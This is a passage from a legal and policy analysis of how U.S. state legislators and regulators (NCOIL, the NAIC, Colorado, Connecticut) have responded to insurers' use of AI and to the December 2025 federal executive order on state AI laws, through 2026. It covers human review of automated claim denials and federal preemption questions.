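Under that draft, the software's matching rule counts as an algorithm, and rejecting the bill counts as denying a claim. An employee would therefore have to compare the bill with the facts and the policy without relying on the software, and then check the software's result. The insurer would record the employee's name and title, the time and the reason. Its notice would give the clinic a contact and state that an algorithm was not the sole basis for the denial. If the insurer let the software reject the bill without this review, it would violate the human review requirement and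 that statement would be false.

The council's text would not require anyone to review the clinic's bill. The matching software probably counts as an AI system, because the definition covers machine-based systems whose output influences decisions. The insurer would have to include the software in its written program, assess its risks and keep documentation for examiners. The clinic would get no new right to an explanation.

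When a bill really is a duplicate, human review adds cost and almost no protection. Review could help a patient who had the same test twice in one day if the software wrongly flagged the second bill as a duplicate. An employee who read the medical record might catch that error, but one who saw only the two matching bills probably would not. Under the council's approach, the insurer might find the fault while testing its software. Fixing it would then help every affected patient, but perhaps months after the denials.

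Wieske gave other examples of denials that he thought needed no human review, such as a claim on a policy that had already paid its maximum. He agreed that a person should oversee complicated medical decisions. Requiring human review only for denials that call for judgment would have answered many of his objections.

He also said that in many cases "90-plus percent" of health claims are processed automatically. The figure is his own estimate and includes claims that software approves, which NCOIL's draft would not affect unless "adjust" had its wider meaning. The draft's cost would depend mainly on how many denials are automatic, and nobody at the meeting gave that number.

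### The Atlanta debate

NCOIL's committee discussed both texts in Atlanta on 14 November 2025. According to NCOIL's *Draft Minutes* (2025), Dilan called his model a "conversation starter". He said the industry's message in Chicago was that it wanted nothing at all, which he thought "could be short-sighted". He praised the council for offering an alternative and suggested that the committee might combine the two texts or adopt them separately. He said he had limited his own model to claims because he did not know how insurers used AI internally and wanted a narrow consumer protection.

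Wieske doubted that human review alone would protect consumers. A qualified employee could accept the software's answer and close the file. NCOIL's draft forbids this by requiring independent analysis, but an examiner would have trouble proving what an employee had thought about.

Dave Almeida of Blood Cancer United, a patient group, supported a model law because it would set a minimum standard across the states, but he did not specifically endorse Dilan's text. He called the council's proposal "a step in the right direction" and asked for specific attention to prior authorization, so that patients would not face more obstacles to necessary care.

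Matt Overturf of NAMIC said a model law for property and casualty insurers was premature and unnecessary. If the insurance code forbids a person to do something, he argued, it also forbids an insurer to do it with AI. Matt Lehman, an Indiana representative, answered with a case from an insurance agent. The agent had been preparing a quote for a home when the process stopped. The underwriter explained that "between AI and other factors" the home did not qualify. Lehman asked how regulation could be premature when insurers were already using AI to make such decisions.

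Overturf replied that the software was applying the same underwriting guidelines a person would have, and had reached the same result sooner. That may be true, but Lehman was complaining that nobody had explained the decision. In the past, he said, a person would have finished the quote and given feedback. Existing law might well prohibit rejecting the home for an unfair reason, but the homeowner would have to know the reason to challenge it.

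Neither proposal would have solved Lehman's problem, because NCOIL's draft did not cover underwriting, and the council's text covered it but did not require insurers to explain individual decisions. Senator George Lang of Ohio, who expected AI to lower costs for consumers, came closer to a solution by suggesting that insurers let AI make the decision, tell the customer that it had, and offer an appeal to a person. Overturf did not know of any such disclosure in current use and said he would raise the idea with NAMIC's members.

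Dilan pressed Overturf on whether people still looked at basically every aspect of insurers' work. "I would imagine so in some way, shape, or form," Overturf answered, adding that market conduct examinations would find violations of the insurance code whether or not AI was involved. Wieske was less confident in the existing system because he thought complaints alone gave regulators too little information about what happened inside companies. He estimated that an insurance department handles roughly 11,000 complaints a year, depending on the size of the state, while health insurers process three billion claims nationwide.

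Miranda Motter of AHIP, which represents health insurers, said that insurers were not using AI to deny prior authorization requests "when there are clinical issues at hand". Her statement did not address administrative denials, such as those issued because a policy does not cover a service. NCOIL's draft would have required human review of both clinical and administrative denials.

The committee did not vote on either text. Because the large trade groups opposed the draft, the committee could not use NCOIL's faster route to a vote, so the earliest it could vote was at the spring meeting in April 2026.

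## The executive order and NCOIL's response, December 2025 to December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025, four weeks after NCOIL's committee debated its model law in Atlanta. In July, the Senate had refused to preempt state AI laws, so the order relies mainly on powers that federal agencies already have. The published order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not mention insurance.

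### Lawsuits, funding conditions and a proposed statute

Trump divided the work among several agencies and advisers.

| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | 10 January 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Secretary of Commerce | Make states with listed laws ineligible for some broadband money | 11 March 2026 |
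| All agencies | Assess whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants | None |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's truthful output | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce's list |
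| White House advisers on AI and science | Draft a federal statute preempting state AI laws | None |

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. It is an instruction to federal officials, and only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorized can displace state law. The order requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law". State AI laws therefore stayed in force after Trump signed the order. To displace them, the task force has to persuade judges, the two commissions have to find the power in existing statutes, and Congress would have to pass the proposed statute.

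Laws written only for insurers would be harder to challenge in court than most state AI laws. If the task force sued over Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' algorithms, it could argue, as the order suggests, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. But the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Western & Southern Life Insurance Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1981) that the McCarran-Ferguson Act had removed that limit on state insurance regulation. The order also suggests arguing that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. Colorado could answer with reverse preemption, unless the federal rule came from a statute that specifically relates to insurance. An FTC policy statement would add little, because under McCarran-Ferguson the FTC Act applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it.

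McCarran-Ferguson would not protect a state law from a First Amendment claim, since Congress cannot waive the Constitution's protection of speech by statute. The order singles out state laws that may unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information. A state requirement that insurers notify customers about their use of AI could be challenged on that ground, although courts often allow states to require factual disclosures from businesses.

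Reverse preemption would also be a weak defense against the funding conditions. An agency could ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce an AI law while it receives a grant. A state that signed would be consenting to give up enforcement, as it would have under the Senate's broadband version of the moratorium. The order's broadband condition is narrower than the Senate's because it covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left for purposes other than building networks.

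The order directly criticizes one state law, Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, which bans "algorithmic discrimination". Hilton (2025), in *Legislators 'greatly disturbed' by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI*, described Colorado's separate insurance rules immediately after that criticism, which makes the two easy to confuse. Hilton also quoted the law firm Gibson Dunn, which expected the government to rely on preemption and interstate commerce and thought neither argument "would likely succeed".

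*Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that by mid-June 2026 the White House had given no indication that it had sued a state over an AI law or withheld money under the order, which suggests that it had not enforced the order against any insurance law. The White House also said it would not target state laws that protect consumers or prevent fraud. Many insurance laws fit that description, but the order contains no such exemption. Its list of topics that the proposed federal statute should leave to the states includes child safety and states' own use of AI, but not consumer protection or insurance, though advisers may add "other topics".

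### The NCOIL and NAIC statements

NCOIL's officers responded on 15 December that they were "greatly disturbed" by the order, a stronger phrase than any in their earlier statement on the moratorium. They repeated most of their earlier argument, citing constituents' worries about AI and the role of states as laboratories of democracy. They added that people should not lose state protections during "such polarization and gridlock in Washington D.C." They also called the order "questionable" and predicted that the courts would address it (NCOIL), but did not name a constitutional problem or explain how the order would affect an insurance law. As in the earlier statement, McCarran-Ferguson appeared only in the standard description of NCOIL at the end.

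The NAIC issued its statement a day later and discussed insurance in more detail. According to the law firm Foley, the NAIC warned that the order could affect routine analytical tools and prevent regulators from addressing risks in pricing, underwriting and claims "even when no true AI is involved". It also expected legal uncertainty to delay business decisions and consumer protections. It asked the administration to reconsider, or at least to affirm that states regulate AI in insurance.

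The warning about routine tools repeated the NAIC's complaint about the moratorium, but it had less support in the text of the order. The moratorium explicitly covered statistical modeling and data analytics. The order defines neither AI nor a state AI law, so its effect on an ordinary pricing formula would depend on how federal officials read those terms. The explicit statement about insurance that the NAIC requested would have settled the matter at less expense than a lawsuit.

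### From the February draft to the April resolution

Erik Dilan, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the draft model law, also sponsored NCOIL's formal response, the *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026). The first public version is dated 19 February. NCOIL scheduled the resolution for a 12 March interim meeting of the committee on state-federal relations, which Dilan chairs. By 18 March, NCOIL had moved it to the agenda of the Financial Services and Multi-Lines Issues Committee, which had debated the model law (NCOIL's *30 Day Materials and General Schedule* (2026)). That committee and the Executive Committee both adopted the resolution in Louisville on 19 April.

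The wording barely changed in those two months, and nothing members said at the March meeting led to a substantive change. The adopted text, NCOIL's *Resolution Affirming U.S. State-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2026), corrects a misspelling of "overseeing" and removes a stray word from the second recommendation, but keeps a mistaken citation to the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

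NCOIL argues that states keep their authority to legislate and regulate insurance unless Congress passes an act "relating specifically to the business of insurance", and that Congress has passed no such act on insurers' use of AI. It cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the federal financial reform law, as a recent example of Congress affirming the states' primary role. Neither officers' statement had made this legal argument, although the NAIC had made a version of it in June 2025.

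The claim is mostly sound as a summary of the law, but it is too simple. It omits the limits the Supreme Court set in *Humana* and does not mention that general AI laws that happen to cover insurers are in a weaker position. NCOIL calls the executive order "constitutionally questionable" without giving a reason, and it does not discuss grant conditions, against which McCarran-Ferguson offers the least protection. It cites the ten-year moratorium as part of a "concerning trend" but does not mention that the Senate voted 99–1 against it.

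NCOIL makes three recommendations to the states:

1. Take appropriate steps, possibly including legislation, to protect consumers without hindering innovation, and make sure that legislators oversee their insurance regulators.
2. Regulate insurers' AI through principles, including transparency, accountability, data integrity and "fair discrimination".
3. Coordinate laws, regulation and education across states while leaving room for local conditions.

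"Fair discrimination" presumably means charging people different prices when their risks differ, which insurance law permits. The point about overseeing regulators reflects NCOIL's long-held view that legislators, not commissioners, should make insurance policy. The third recommendation partly addresses the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, but NCOIL did not say which rules should be uniform.

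NCOIL planned to send the resolution to these federal recipients:

- the majority and minority leaders of the Senate
- the Speaker and minority leader of the House
- the chairs and senior minority members of the Senate Banking and House Financial Services committees
- the Treasury Department, the Federal Insurance Office within it, and the Federal Reserve Board
- other federal insurance legislators and regulators

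It also named two international bodies, the Financial Stability Board and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. These were sensible choices for a dispute about insurance, but NCOIL did not name the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the moratorium had originated, or the Senate Commerce Committee, through which it had passed. It also omitted the Justice and Commerce departments, to which Trump had assigned the order's main tasks. NCOIL did leave room for "other interested parties".

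### How the resolution differs from the draft model law

The resolution contained no definitions, duties for insurers or instructions to a state's commissioner, so it gave legislators nothing to enact. Dilan's 2025 draft contained all three, and a legislator who wanted to require human review of denied claims could have filed it as a bill. Because the resolution's first recommendation treats legislation as optional, an insurer could go on denying claims by software alone even if every state followed the resolution.

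That flexibility probably made the resolution easier to adopt. NAMIC had told the committee in Atlanta that existing insurance law was enough, while Dilan wanted a person involved in every denial. Both positions fit the three recommendations. Jarett Gandolfo, the New York assemblyman who chairs the committee, called the resolution "a big step forward" in NCOIL (2026), the organization's account of the Louisville meeting. It was a step forward on federal preemption, but the committee had not settled the Atlanta dispute over what insurers should have to do.

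### The Boston meeting and the model law's status

Legislators returned to AI at the July 2026 summer meeting in Boston, which drew a record 425 participants. The committee heard one talk on insurers' use of AI and another on the executive order (NCOIL). NCOIL (2026) had announced Steve Armstrong, chief actuary of the insurer Allstate, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell as the speakers.

Armstrong (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, followed an imaginary customer named Maria from shopping for a policy to making a claim and getting an explanation. He proposed that accountability depend on how much a use of AI affects the consumer. Software that helps deny Maria's claim would then need closer oversight than software that helps her compare policies. Dilan's draft made no such distinctions among denials. Armstrong's approach could lead to a better rule, but legislators would still have to decide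 which effects were serious enough to require review by a person, and Allstate has an obvious interest in what they decide.

The draft model law was not on the committee's agenda in April, the first meeting at which it could have reached a vote. NCOIL's *2026 Summer Meeting Boston, MA Presentation Materials* (2026) lists the April minutes, the executive order and the resolution as the documents for the committee's July session, but not the draft. In August, NCOIL's president, Minnesota senator Paul Utke, named five initiatives pending for the annual meeting, set for 19–22 November in Sanibel, Florida. The AI draft was not among them, but he introduced the list with "such as", so the list may have been incomplete (NCOIL).

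None of this proves that Dilan withdrew the draft. He told the committee in Atlanta that legislators should "take our time and get this right", according to NCOIL's *Financial Services & Multi-Lines Issues Committee Draft Minutes* (2026). NCOIL has also recently revived a stalled proposal. In October 2025 a committee declined to adopt a model law on insurers' use of aerial images, but by July 2026 legislators were discussing one again, with new sponsors.

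No account of what the committee did in Sanibel has come to light, nor has any announcement that NCOIL adopted or withdrew the AI model. The last known public debate on the model took place in Atlanta in November 2025. The resolution may have replaced the model in practice, or the sponsors may be waiting for more agreement.

### The June 2026 House draft

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to preempt state AI rules. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had defended the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released draft legislation. It would bar state laws "targeting artificial intelligence model development", such as a requirement that AI companies test models before releasing them. It would not stop states from regulating how people and companies use AI, according to *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI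 Rules* (Rozen and Shepardson, 2026).

On that description, most state rules on insurers' AI would survive because they regulate how insurers use it. For example, a human review requirement governs how an insurer decides claims, whoever built the software, and a commissioner can order an insurer to stop using a discriminatory pricing model. The 2025 moratorium was much broader, covering the use of automated decision systems as well as the models themselves.

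If a state requires an insurer that builds its own pricing model to test it for racial discrimination before using it, the insurer might argue that the state is regulating the model's development. The state could answer that the rule concerns the prices customers pay, and that the insurer is not releasing the model to the public. The state would probably have the better argument, though the result would depend on how the final bill defined development. If the state law applied only to insurance, the state could also invoke reverse preemption.

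Obernolte and Trahan released the text for comment before introducing a bill. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents large technology companies, praised it. The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the draft would leave oversight largely to a federal government that had failed to pass meaningful protections. Within two weeks, Levy reported "withering criticism" from important members of both parties, so in June the draft was far from becoming law.

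### State and NAIC action in 2026

States kept legislating after the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy group, told Levy that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Many of the new bills were narrower than earlier ones. Colorado repealed and rewrote parts of the general AI law that Trump had criticized. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, covers automated technology used in "consequential decisions" and requires the companies that use it to give people notices, among other duties (Taft).

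Insurance commissioners concentrated on examining companies. In March the NAIC began a pilot of its AI Systems Evaluation Tool, which helps regulators assess an insurer's governance, data and risk management. About 11 or 12 states took part, according to Mitchell Williams (2026). Commissioner Nathan Houdek reported that the states were using it to examine insurers' finances and treatment of customers, and in more general inquiries (NAIC (2026)). Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC widened the pilot to machine learning in September.

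The pilot gives regulators some of the inside information that J.P. Wieske of the American InsurTech Council had said in Atlanta they lacked. Because states are using the tool in existing examinations, it is also less exposed to preemption than a new AI statute. Its weakness is that it gives regulators information about an insurer's systems but gives customers no new right to an explanation or a human decision.

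An NAIC working group was also drafting a framework for the companies that sell data and models to insurers. Under it, insurers would remain responsible for complying with the law when they use a vendor's product. At an August meeting, Nevada's regulators said that a vendor's mathematics should be kept confidential, but that consumers should be able to learn when an outside model affected them and what data it used, so that they could correct mistakes. Nevada's position comes closer than either proposal in Atlanta to helping the homeowner whose application stopped "between AI and other factors". Carlton Fields' *Around the Track* (2026) reported that the working group might finish in time for the NAIC's fall meeting.

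Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, still wanted an NAIC model law. In an August interview with Ross (2026), he said that other state and federal bodies "don't do a good job" when they try to regulate insurance, and that a model law would help preserve the state system.

Connecticut proposed going further than the NAIC's 2023 model bulletin, which calls for testing but sets no schedule. The proposal, reported on 4 December 2026, would require insurers to test the AI they use in underwriting and claims on an ongoing basis, and to have ways to halt unauthorized actions by AI systems (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). The second requirement suggests concern about software that can act without waiting for an employee. NCOIL's 2025 draft addressed that risk only for claim denials.
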